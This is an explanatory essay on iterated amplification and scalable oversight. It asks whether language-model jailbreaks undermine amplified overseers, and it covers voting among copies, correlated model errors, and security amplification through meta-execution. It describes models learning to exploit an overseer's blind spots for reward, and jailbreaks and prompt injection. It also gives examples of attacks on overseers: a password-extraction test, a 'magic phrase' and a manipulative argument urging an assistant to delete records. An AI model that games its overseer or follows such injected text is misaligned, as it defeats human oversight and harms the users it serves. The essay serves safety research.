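# Whether language model jailbreaks count as evidence against amplification-based oversight

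## Amplification, distillation and jailbreaks: what the question is

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it between 2016 and 2018. A person and many copies of a weak AI model together give better answers than the model gives alone, and a new model learns to reproduce those answers. Researchers classify the method as scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) still lists it among the leading techniques for keeping such systems controllable.

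Christiano also argued that a group built in this way could be harder to manipulate than any one of its members. Language models have since proved easy to manipulate. People regularly find inputs, known as jailbreaks, that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The question is whether this lowers the chance that anyone can make an amplified overseer secure. An overseer here is the person, model or group that judges or directs another system's behaviour during training or use.

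### The training cycle

Training needs some signal of how well a system is doing. In Go, a program can compute who won, and for labelling photographs, a person can supply the right answers. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) consider harder tasks that they describe as "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks or understand enough of them to grade an attempt, so developers often use a proxy such as user satisfaction. A system that optimizes hard enough for a proxy may maintain a false appearance of success or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

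Their alternative starts from a human expert, H, and a model, X, that answers questions. One round goes as follows.

1. H receives a question and writes a subquestion whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question. The composite of H and the copies goes by the name Amplify(H, X).
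4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, until it gives directly roughly what the composite reached slowly.
5. The improved X takes the place of the old copies, and the round begins again.

The first three steps are amplification: many calls to a model, working together, make up a slower system that is better in some respect. The fourth is distillation, in which one fast model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a slower system. (To spare the expert's time, the 2018 paper also trained a second model to imitate H's part.)

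Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives the loop in one line of pseudocode, A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), and compares it with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network proposes moves, a search procedure runs the network many times to find better ones, and the network is then trained to predict the search's results. The comparison fails in one respect, because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas nothing outside iterated amplification defines a good answer. The method needs a person, H, because the standard for a good answer lies in how H splits questions and weighs the answers that come back.

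X starts out answering at random, so it can't help H. It therefore first learns the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers, and the process repeats. The copies of X don't need to collaborate efficiently. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies together do 10% better than one, the combined system is already worth learning from.

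The tree of subquestions is discarded when training ends. The single network that remains approximates the group's answers but may reach them in quite a different way.

### A small question tree

One of the paper's five test problems is to find where an item ends up after a permutation is applied several times. A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a list to an item in the same list, with no two items sent to the same item. The experiments used lists of up to 64 items, but eight are enough to show the method by hand. Let the permutation σ send 1 to 4, 4 to 7, 7 to 2, 2 to 8, 8 to 3, 3 to 6, 6 to 5, and 5 back to 1. The problem is to find σ⁵(1), the item that 1 reaches after five applications.

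H's rule for applying σ an odd number of times, 2k + 1, is to apply it k times, then k times more, then once. For five applications, k is 2.

- What is σ⁵(1)?
  - What is σ²(1)? A copy of X answers 7 (1 goes to 4, and 4 to 7).
  - What is σ²(7)? Another copy answers 8 (7 goes to 2, and 2 to 8).
  - What is σ(8)? H looks this up directly and gets 3.
  - H reports 3.

H handled only a few numbers and never read the whole permutation, whereas X processed all of it, because its network takes in the full context before answering anything.

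The gain comes from repetition. H can square or cube a permutation by lookup alone, so X learns those powers first. The composite can then compute powers four to seven, and once X has learned those, eight to fifteen. Two more doublings bring it to 63, the largest power in the experiment. To find σ¹¹(1), for instance, H asks X for σ⁵(1), which is 3, then for σ⁵(3), which is 7, and looks up σ(7), which is 2. X has already learned fifth powers by then, so it answers both questions directly, without breaking them into further questions.

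Mistakes also pass up the tree. H trusts the subanswers, so if the first copy had answered 2 instead of 7, H would have asked for σ²(2), received 3, looked up σ(3) and reported 6. Christiano and colleagues saw this effect in their accuracy curves, where the composite did slightly worse at each depth than X did one level down, because several answers had to be right at once.

On all five problems the method learned almost as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of decompositions from the expert, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. But the "expert" was a hand-written algorithm. When OpenAI announced the work, it said that a real human would introduce complications and that it had not tried one yet. So the results support the claim that the cycle can run stably without an outside measure of success. They don't show whether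 people can split up messy real questions, and they provide no evidence about security because the experiments included no adversary.

The intended use looks more like another example in the paper, a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. H might ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about usefulness leads to others about likely ridership, waiting times and which passengers each design serves badly. Choosing a design also requires weighing years of construction noise against shorter journeys, which is a value judgement. The hope is that X learns how H makes such judgements as well as the facts.

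### The idealised limit

Suppose that H can consult two copies of the model, that the first model is useless, and that every distillation is perfect. After one round, the model imitates one person. After two, it imitates a person with two equally able assistants, or three people in all. After n rounds, it imitates 2ⁿ − 1 people, which is 1,023 for ten rounds.

If this process repeated without end, the result would be a person who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody could run HCH, but it describes what the training aims at. William Saunders, in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, treats it as a bound on what the method could accomplish with a human overseer.

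Security could fail in two places. Some input might turn the people inside HCH against their task, or HCH might be sound while the trained network, which only approximates it, is not. Cotra's requirements for the scheme cover both. Amplification must preserve alignment, meaning that the group still acts in its user's interests if its members do, and distillation must preserve it as well. Her only other requirement, on capability, is that some human experts can solve any solvable problem, given enough helpers, memory and time. Christiano did not claim to know that HCH would keep reflecting the judgement of the person it starts from. He saw a tension, because a more guarded person makes the system more likely to respect that person's interests but less capable.

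### Why an overseer has to withstand crafted input

If a model is rewarded whenever its overseer approves, training favours whatever wins approval, whether or not the approval is deserved. Exploiting a blind spot in the overseer then earns as much reward as good work and is often easier, so the model is trained partly to exploit its overseer. This can happen without anyone intending it. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, observes in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that the adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as stochastic gradient descent, the routine that adjusts a network's weights during training.

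A model's incentive to fool the composite depends on the kind of distillation. A model that only copies the composite's answers gains nothing by fooling it. FAR.AI rates the imitative form of iterated amplification as medium risk, and other scalable oversight methods as high risk, in a table it labels subjective. The rating for the imitative form is not lower because a model that puts questions to copies of itself may know its own weak points very well, and one bad answer could "infect" the rest of the tree. The medium rating covers only imitation, which the 2018 experiments used. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead learn a reward function from the composite and train X to maximise it, which would bring the incentive back.

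Crafted input can also come from outside, for example in a long document whose author knows that an overseer will read it. Christiano's essay *Universality and Security Amplification* uses the word "attack" for any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person on the other end of the conversation. His example is a clever argument that persuades one copy of himself to sabotage the group. If ten copies see the same argument, all ten become saboteurs. He therefore distinguishes reliability amplification, which combines copies to make chance failures rarer, from security amplification, which combines them to make harmful inputs harder to find.

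### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Developers fine-tune language models on examples of desired behaviour, partly so that the models will decline harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) describes the typical jailbreak as an adversarial change to the prompt. Prompt injection is text in the material a model is processing, such as a web page or an email, that redirects the model away from its user's instructions. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. Prompt injection is therefore closer to Christiano's "attack", although most of the argument has been about jailbreaks.

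Both were common when researchers surveyed the field in 2024. *Scaling Trends* (2024) reports that even the most capable systems were vulnerable to them despite concerted efforts at defence, and *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) adds that some systems misbehave with no attacker involved. A year earlier, FAR.AI had said it knew of no machine learning system doing a non-trivial job that had ever withstood a well-resourced attack. Most plans for aligning a powerful system rely on helper models to train or check it, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* concludes that a wide variety of those plans will fail if the helpers are exploitable.

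### Three assumptions about the overseer

Applying that conclusion to amplification assumes that an amplified overseer would be vulnerable in the way language models are. The overseer in Christiano's security argument differs from a chatbot in three ways, and the dispute is about whether those differences would remain in a real system.

**The overseer derives from a human.** Amplification starts with a careful person. Christiano has in mind a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom colleagues have briefed on every known danger. The weaknesses that amplification must remove are therefore initially that person's. A language model, by contrast, is trained on a vast body of text and then trained to refuse some requests.

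Saunders distinguishes two pictures of the overseer that readers of Christiano tend to conflate. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between fifteen minutes and a day to spend on an input and may read as much of it as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may look only at very small inputs from a finite set, and passes everything else to other copies unread. Saunders mostly used the first picture himself before deciding that Christiano's approach depends on the second. The set is restricted so that it is small enough for people to check for attacks in advance.

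**The work is explicitly decomposed.** People can write down and inspect the steps that break a question into pieces, as with σ⁵(1), and no worker relies on an intuition that needs the whole input at once. Christiano accepted that this makes the system less capable. His example is translation from French to English in which no translator ever sees a full sentence. The quality drops, and after enough rounds of amplification the system may have no knowledge of French and be able to suggest only that the user consult a dictionary.

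## Reliability amplification: voting among copies that sometimes fail

Splitting a task among many workers creates more chances for it to go wrong. Suppose that each of ten copies of a model fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, and that any one failure ruins the combined answer. The group then fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If the next model failed at exactly that rate, a group of ten of its copies would fail about 63% of the time. Christiano addressed this problem in October 2016, calling it reliability amplification. He stated it for policies in general, where a policy is anything that maps inputs to outputs, such as a person, a trained model, or a group of either.

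### The definition

Christiano starts with a policy that is almost benign, where a benign policy is roughly one that never works against its user. A policy is ε-close to a benign one if their total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event, is at most ε. We can picture this as a coin toss that selects an aligned policy with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. The task is to use such a policy to build another of similar capability that is δ-close to benign, with δ much smaller than ε.

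This model of failure is pessimistic because it treats a bad draw as an adversary rather than someone who makes mistakes. It is also optimistic, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the input and a policy counts as benign only if it is benign on every input.

### Deliberation and approval voting

Christiano's scheme draws three agents from the policy. They discuss the decision, and each proposes an action. Each then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

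Three aligned agents will produce an aligned action. Two or three adversaries will defeat the scheme, but when ε is 1% this occurs in only about 0.03% of draws (3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³). A single adversary occurs in about 2.9% of draws, and the outcome then depends on how the group chooses among proposals. If it chose at random, the overall failure rate would stay at 1%, so the two aligned agents must do better than chance at recognising each other or a good action. If they always succeed, the failure rate falls from ε to order ε², here from 1% to 0.03%. If the adversary still wins one time in ten, the rate falls to about 0.32%, and a second application of the scheme brings it to about 0.1%.

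Engineers have long protected computers from faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. This works because the calculation has one right answer, which every run without a fault will produce. Many decisions don't have a single right answer. Suppose a policy picks at random from 100 answers, 99 good and one bad. If the copies of the policy that pick good answers can't agree on one, voting can't distinguish the bad answer from the good ones, and the failure rate stays at 1%.

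A series of decisions is harder still because each agent may have its own plan. If the group adopts one agent's opening move, it then depends on that agent to carry the plan through. The agents therefore need a joint plan that the others could continue if one failed.

The scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability. Two people deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably make a bad decision, because even if they reject its proposal, it can steer them towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw they can't see.

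### Paying for reliability with capability

The agents spend part of their time arguing and criticising, which leaves less for the task itself. Voting therefore costs some capability, and amplification has to earn it back. Let one round of capability amplification add Δ′ to capability and multiply the failure rate by R′. Let one round of voting subtract Δ from capability and divide the failure rate by R. After m rounds of amplification and n rounds of voting, capability has changed by mΔ′ − nΔ and the failure rate by a factor of R′ᵐ/Rⁿ. Some mixture of the two improves both if

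Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

With ten parts, R′ is about 10. In the best case for voting, R is about 33, so the condition holds if a vote loses less than about one and a half times what a round of amplification gains. If the adversary wins one time in ten, R is only about 3, and a vote can lose at most about half of that gain. The best-case R grows as failures become rarer, because voting reduces the failure rate from ε to order ε², a factor of order 1/ε. Christiano thought it quite plausible, though not certain, that some procedure would meet the condition. He also noted that the reliability of the person and of the training procedure limits how far the failure rate can fall.

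Voting matters more when distillation trains a model to imitate the group, because the model will copy the group's failures. A model trained by reinforcement learning to win the group's approval already has some protection. An overseer that fails 1% of the time shifts the average reward by only 0.01, so the model should still avoid actions that the overseer usually penalizes heavily.

### Independent and shared failures

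The fall from 1% to 0.03% assumes that the copies fail independently. If a fifth of each copy's failures are instead shared by all the copies, then every copy fails in 0.2% of cases, and adding voters cannot bring the failure rate below that.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives the general rule for a majority vote. Let p be the probability that a single copy fails on a given case. As the number of voters grows, the vote's failure rate approaches the share of cases where p is above one half, plus half the share where p is exactly one half. A large vote therefore removes nearly all failures on cases that each copy usually gets right, but makes failure nearly certain on cases that each copy usually gets wrong. The table applies this rule to a simple majority vote in which the sound copies always agree.

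| Kind of failure | One copy | Three copies | Very many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 1% on every input | 1% | 0.03% | near 0% |
| 1% overall, a fifth of it shared by all copies | 1% | 0.22% | 0.2% |
| An input on which each copy fails 60% of the time | 60% | 65% | near 100% |
| An input that defeats every copy | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that fails on 1% of attempts at any question has the same average failure rate as a model that always fails on the same 1% of questions, but voting among copies helps only with the first. If no aligned agent recognises a shared mistake, voting won't remove it. Distillation can then pass the mistake on to the next model, and thousands of copies of that model will repeat it.

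### Tests of voting

Richard Möhn, with funding from Christiano, investigated whether amplification needs an explicit voting step. He deliberately made the overseer in the 2018 question-answering system fail and measured how the failure rate changed. In a very small model on easy tasks, the distilled model became more reliable than the composite system it was trained to imitate. Random mistakes would be expected to produce this result, because they differ from one example to the next and partly cancel in training. A mistake that the overseer made every time would not be expected to cancel. Möhn thought the experiments yielded few insights and said his own errors had spoiled some of them. He had planned a version with reinforcement learning but left alignment research in 2020, and his published results cover only the supervised version.

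Voting had a much larger success in 2025. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. At one mistake per thousand steps, a task that long would contain about a thousand mistakes. Each call to the underlying model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-mini, included a written strategy and the current position, and the model had to give only the next move and the resulting position. For each move, MAKER sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

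If the right answer comes up with probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

When p is 0.999 and k is 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so a run of a million moves has about a 99.9% chance of having no errors. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer runs need only slightly more votes per step.

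The formula requires the right answer to be more likely than any wrong one at every step. The puzzle also suits voting because the written strategy leaves only one correct next move. Even here, the errors were not fully independent. If they had been, at most one or two steps should have had wrong answers in both of the first two votes, but Meyerson and colleagues counted considerably more when they accepted rambling or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers removed some of the shared errors, though one step still needed 18 rounds of voting. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) classifies MAKER's voting as random redundancy, distinct from the splitting of the task. The experiment also included no deliberate attempts to make the voters fail.

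*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require good answers to agree with each other. One model generates an answer, several identical checkers each approve or reject it, and the generator tries again if too few approve. In one test, a user insisted on a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, and the generator gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 attempts. Requiring approval from four of six checkers cut the failure rate to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of an unchecked answer. In another test, a hostile customer tried to extract a password from a service chatbot, which leaked it in 11 of 50 attempts (22%). The same voting rule cut that rate to 3.2%.

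Those results came from old models (GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5) and one fixed prompt in each test. The hostile message was also a fairly weak attack, since most attempts still produced a safe answer that the checkers could let through. Watts and Sokol prove that failures can fall exponentially with the amount of checking, provided that the answer most likely to be approved is safe. They concede that nobody can fully guarantee this when the number of possible answers is huge. If an attacker found an unsafe answer that the checkers were most likely to approve, the condition would fail and adding checkers would help the attacker.

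### How often models make the same mistake

Christiano's scheme uses copies of a single policy, and when that policy is a language model, the copies' errors are far from independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this on Fermi estimation, which involves making rough guesses at unknown quantities. On three of four data sets, the errors of two draws from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9. Subtracting the average error on each question removed almost all of this correlation. The draws therefore varied independently around the same wrong value for each question, so averaging them removes the variation but not the shared error.

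Voting over discrete answers has the same problem. In a test of workflow planning, *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) found that when a wrong plan won the vote among samples from Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won again in a separate run on 24 of 25 tasks. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that voting over three identical calls changed accuracy on legal documents by at most about 0.4 percentage points. One of its four models gave the same answer all twelve times on every item, so voting could not change that model's answers.

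Researchers often express the loss from correlated errors as an effective number of votes. If N voters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth about 2.6 independent votes. The study also tested giving each voter a different reasoning strategy and concluded that this didn't solve the problem.

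Using different models helps somewhat. The Fermi study found correlations of about 0.6 between models on most of its data, compared with 0.9 within a single model. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

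The pattern holds for panels of models that act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in a thousand. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%, while independent judges of the same quality would have scored about 94%. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

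Newer models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges, compared with about 0.2 in a bank of ten weaker judges. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, so retraining doesn't make votes independent either. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number of independent votes doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. On one benchmark, the majority vote of the three strong judges was correct 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven that had far more independent information.

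People seem to share fewer errors than language models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three language models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. An amplified overseer wouldn't automatically benefit from the lower correlation among people, because its copies would all derive from one person.

All these studies measured ordinary mistakes on test questions. None measured how often a policy turns against its user, which is what Christiano means by failure. Still, their results make it a poor default to assume that copies of a language model fail independently.

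### Jailbreaks as shared failures

A jailbreak is an extreme case of shared failure, because someone has chosen the input to make the model fail. All the copies have the same weights, so an input that reliably defeats one will defeat the others too. When an attack works only occasionally, drawing more answers and checking them can help, as it did with the password. But an attacker who can try many inputs can keep the ones that succeed more than half the time, and a majority vote makes those succeed even more often. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that majority voting also doesn't reliably protect learned judges, which are trained models that score or approve another model's outputs.

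Under Christiano's definition, a policy that is ε-close to a benign one misbehaves with probability at most ε on every input. If the jailbroken answer counts as misbehaviour, a jailbreak that works nine times in ten puts ε at 0.9 or higher, and a majority vote among three copies would fail 97% of the time. Christiano intended security amplification, not voting, to handle policies that are benign on most inputs but fail on a few. Jailbreaks are evidence about how hard that is, but they don't settle whether voting can make random failures rarer.

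## Security amplification: making harmful inputs harder to find

Christiano proposed security amplification in October 2016 to deal with inputs that defeat every copy of a policy. He measured a policy's security by how hard it is to find an input on which the policy behaves badly. Security amplification uses a policy A, along with any other available tools, to build a policy A⁺ for which bad inputs are much harder to find. He admitted that "behaves badly" is imprecise. He meant roughly that the policy fails to do even approximately what its user wants, so a small error in an answer wouldn't count.

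He measured how hard bad inputs are to find rather than how common they are, because their frequency among random inputs is a poor guide to what happens when someone searches for them. Suppose a policy fails on any text that contains one particular string of twelve letters. Random text will almost never contain the string, but anyone who learns it can use it at once. Conversely, if finding a bad input takes exponentially long, nobody will find one in practice, however many exist.

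The effort needed to find a bad input can be measured in time, queries or money. It depends on the attacker's access, since someone who can inspect a model's weights faces a different task from someone who can only send it messages. Christiano asked only that security amplification significantly increase some notion of difficulty, whereas he wanted capability amplification to bring improvement in every direction. That makes the security goal easier to reach, but a policy could count as more secure even if one kind of attacker finds it as easy to defeat as before.

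### Removing weaknesses that came from people

Trickery, threats or a fault in the software that collects a person's judgements can make the person judge surprisingly badly, and a model that imitates the person well will go wrong on the same inputs. Christiano's plan was to train a model on a person, use security amplification to reduce the inherited weaknesses, train a new model on the result, and repeat. The models needn't become more capable from one round to the next. Weaknesses introduced by the training itself would remain, and he treated those as a separate problem.

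Christiano also said that security amplification couldn't protect an overseer from the model it is training. Each round ends with distillation, which already requires an overseer that understands what the model is doing, an ability he calls informed oversight.

If the plan worked, a weak but trustworthy overseer could score the results of a very wide search. A wider search is normally more likely to find an option that the overseer wrongly approves, but this would no longer be a danger if the overseer's mistakes were too hard for the search to find.

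### Why the gains must multiply

Christiano's definition allows A⁺ to be very slow. If A answers in one second, A⁺ may take a day. Another round built directly on A⁺ would take 86,400 days, or about 237 years, so a fast model has to learn to reproduce A⁺ before the next round begins.

Let C be the effort needed to find a bad input for the starting policy. If each round multiplies that effort by g, it reaches C × gⁿ after n rounds. If each round adds a fixed amount d, it reaches C + nd. Suppose C is 100 hours. Doubling the effort each round brings it to 102,400 hours after ten rounds and about 105 million after twenty. Adding 100 hours each round brings it to 1,100 hours after ten rounds and 2,100 after twenty.

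Christiano wanted very high security after a realistic number of rounds, which rules out adding only a fixed amount of security per round. If every round takes the defender about the same effort, the defender's total effort would then have to grow in proportion to the attacker's. If each round instead doubles the work needed to find a harmful input, the defender can answer an attacker who can do twice the work by running one more round. The factor g by which each round multiplies that work doesn't have to be large. A gain of 10% per round multiplies it by a million in 145 rounds, while doubling takes 20. But g has to stay above one in every round, including after distillation.

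### The entry condition

Christiano thought security amplification was probably possible only if the starting policy was already fairly secure. If random inputs often make that policy fail, the method is unlikely to work.

The workers in an amplified group write messages to each other, and any of those messages could by chance be a bad input. Suppose one message in a thousand makes a worker fail, and a single failure ruins the result. A computation with 1,000 messages then goes wrong about 63% of the time, even without an attacker. If the rate is one in a million, the computation goes wrong about 0.1% of the time.

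In 2016, Christiano believed that people meet the condition, because he thought others couldn't reliably exploit a careful person. This was a judgement, and he offered no measurement to support it. Language models handle most ordinary requests without turning against their users, so random inputs may not be much of an obstacle. But people do reliably exploit these models, which Christiano thought they couldn't do to a careful person. Jailbreaks are therefore a reason to doubt that a language model is a good enough starting policy, but they leave open whether a person is.

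### Meta-execution

Christiano's proposed method is meta-execution, in which the workers are copies of A and none of them reads the whole input. Each worker sees a few small pieces and refers to everything else by pointers, which are labels such as [red] and [blue] for things it hasn't opened. In the permutation experiments of 2018, by contrast, the model read the whole permutation before answering anything.

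Workers communicate in messages made of text and pointers. The process starts with a message such as "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" The input behind [blue] could be as long as a book, but the worker who receives the message sees one sentence and two labels. That worker can do four things:

- open a pointer and read the message behind it, which may contain more pointers
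- create a new worker
- send a message to another worker and read the reply
- answer the original question, which ends the job

Suppose a worker has to find the smallest number in a long list. The worker can describe the list as "first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]" and ask a colleague for the smallest element in [purple]. The colleague splits [purple] in the same way and replies with another pointer, and the worker asks someone else whether the number it points to is smaller than [green], so nobody ever sees the whole list.

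The system also produces its final answer in pieces. It asks for the first character of the answer and then for the rest. It can identify a character by its numerical code, and a number by asking whether it is zero and whether it is even. Everything can eventually be reduced to yes-or-no questions.

Messages and workers never change. When a worker answers a question, the system keeps the old version of the worker and stores a new one that remembers the exchange. Christiano preferred this design because a worker only has to decide which reply would be accurate and helpful. If workers could alter shared records, each would also need to know how the others were using them. The workers share a budget, for example a billion operations, and a worker that asks for help must hand over part of its allowance. A worker that runs out has to reply immediately, even if only to ask for more.

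The case for security depends on the attacker's own words reaching only the workers who open small fragments of the input. The other workers read messages written by colleagues, who can choose how to represent the material and will try to avoid creating anything that they or another copy might handle badly. A successful attack therefore has to survive being taken apart and described again by cautious workers. Christiano's forum post *Prize for probable problems* (2018) gives a related description, in which security amplification must reduce unfamiliar material to familiar subtasks after enough steps.

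His largest doubt in 2016 was whether meta-execution could do useful work while keeping the group aligned. Even if it could, he expected it to be hard to tell whether it had improved security. He had tried the method in a programming project called Dwimmer, which made him more optimistic about the general idea but left him unsure whether it was a practical way to automate programming.

He therefore looked for obstructions, meaning weaknesses that don't become much harder to exploit after a round of amplification. He considered three hypothetical weaknesses and warned that he couldn't argue convincingly that meta-execution would deal with any of them.

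### The magic phrase

Suppose that A fails whenever it sees, or even thinks of, the words "not playing solitaire". Reading one letter at a time would not protect it, because a worker who had reached "not playing so" might guess the rest.

A capable enough group might discover the phrase and guard against it. Christiano didn't count this as a solution, because the method should work for a weak A and against attackers cleverer than the defenders. It therefore has to protect against a phrase that none of the defenders know about.

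Meta-execution might handle a sentence containing the phrase as follows.

1. A worker receives a message about "the string with list of characters [x]" and has colleagues sort the characters into words.
2. Different workers each read one word, and can then answer questions about it.
3. Another worker, who has seen none of the words, describes the sentence as "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]".
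4. Behind [y] is the message "does not satisfy the property [z]", and behind [z] is "is currently performing action [w]".

The group can then reason about someone who isn't doing [w], although no worker has read the three words together.

Sending the phrase no longer works by itself. The attacker must create a situation in which some worker is likely to produce the phrase unprompted. Workers can't avoid words they don't know are dangerous, but they can choose their wording partly at random, so no particular unusual phrase is likely to appear.

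This would also make voting useful again, because meta-execution would turn the shared failure caused by the attacker's input into a random one. Every copy still fails on the phrase, but different runs of the system now use different wording, and only some of them will contain it. If the phrase appears in 1% of runs, voting among three independent runs could cut the failure rate to 0.03%, as in the earlier example of random failures.

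This would work only if the runs differed enough. If workers choose their wording as predictably as some language models answer test questions, an attacker can anticipate it. The attacker can also choose a subject that makes particular wording likely. For example, a story about a man who has just put away his cards makes "not playing solitaire" a natural description, so a worker might write those words without ever having seen them in the input.

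Christiano accepted that the method probably couldn't help if the phrase were as common as "one more", because A would then fail the entry condition. He didn't say how unusual a phrase must be for random wording to give good protection.

The procedure might need a thousand careful readings for a message of a thousand words, but repeated rounds can spread out the work. The group can first learn to handle sentences by splitting them into words. Once a distilled model can do this in one step, the next round can handle long messages by splitting them into sentences.

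### The unreasonably compelling argument

Suppose that hearing arguments made by people tends to make A's beliefs more accurate. A more intelligent adversary might still write an argument that convinces A without giving it a good reason. In the worst case, such arguments could persuade A of almost anything. Splitting the text into words doesn't solve this problem, because the group has to judge the argument at some point.

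Meta-execution would also have to split up the judging of an argument. A worker would ask a question such as "does conclusion [x] follow from premises [a] and [b]?" rather than read the argument and notice whether it feels convincing.

For example, suppose a message urges an assistant to delete some company records, arguing that they are worthless because they are more than a year old and all records that old are worthless. One worker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises without knowing that the argument is about records. Other workers can check the age of the records and whether all records that old are worthless. Any emotional passage in the message about urgency plays no part in these checks. The attacker must now get a false premise past a worker who is examining it separately, or mislead the worker who judges how the steps fit together.

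Christiano believed that people could find procedures at least slightly more abstract than a direct appeal to intuition, and that they would trust the results more. He considered this a largely empirical question that people could test without waiting for powerful AI. He thought the most likely failure was that workers would be unable to judge arguments this way and would have to read them directly.

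Even if they can do it, it may not make them safer. By Christiano's test, an argument is unreasonable if a person who fully understood how it had persuaded them would not think they should have been persuaded. A person can apply the test by looking at an outline of their reasoning, with entries such as "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]". If the outline still looks right but the conclusion is wrong, either a single step contained something unreasonably convincing or the outline itself was misleading. In the first case, another round of amplification might fix the problem by splitting the step further.

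An attacker might construct a misleading argument that convinces A, with an outline that also convinces A, and so on at every level of review. Christiano called this a kind of fixed point, and it would be an obstruction in his sense. If such an argument takes F hours to find, no number of rounds can raise the time needed for an attack above F. In the earlier example, where that time starts at 100 hours and doubles each round, growth would stop by the tenth round if F were 100,000 hours.

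Christiano was unsure what to make of arguments that survive every review. He found it very hard to think of a plausible example, and he suspected that such an argument might be convincing for reasons the person endorses, in which case it wouldn't clearly be an attack. But he granted that a plainly wrong argument could conceivably survive every review too. This could happen, for example, if the same gap in A's understanding affects both its reasoning and its reviews of that reasoning, because each new review will repeat the mistake. If an overseer approves a harmful plan for this reason, the plan is harmful even if the overseer endorses its reasons for approving it.

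### The appeal to a broken intuition

Splitting has to stop somewhere, and there may be questions that a person can answer intuitively after twenty seconds without being able to explain the answer. Most of these intuitions may be sound while a few are extremely unreliable. Christiano's example is a thought experiment about simulations and torture, which might make a person panic and respond irrationally. An attacker could try to make an important decision depend on such a response.

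The workers can't look inside the intuition, but they can change how they use it. Christiano suggested asking about random variants of the case, with many details changed, and drawing conclusions from the whole set of responses. Workers could also examine an abstract description of the case for signs that intuition might be unreliable. Finally, they could treat the response as one piece of evidence. If a thought experiment convinces A that some action is extraordinarily important, that is a reason to take the action seriously, but other evidence could outweigh it.

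The attacker then needs an intuition that goes wrong on most variants of the case, shows no sign of error in the abstract description, and is strong enough to outweigh everything else. This is certainly harder than finding one upsetting story. How much harder depends on why the intuition fails. If the failure comes from a particular detail, changing the details should expose it. But every variant will give the same wrong answer if A is wrong about a whole class of cases, as language models were in the Fermi estimates described earlier.

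Christiano replied that if a response survives all these tests, it isn't clear on what grounds anyone would call it a vulnerability. He thought it plausible, though not obvious, that people could relax at that point. His reply is strongest for questions of value, where a person's considered judgement may be the only available standard. It is weaker for questions of fact, such as whether a machine is safe to switch on, because the facts can show that the overseer was wrong.

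### Why meta-execution alone was not enough

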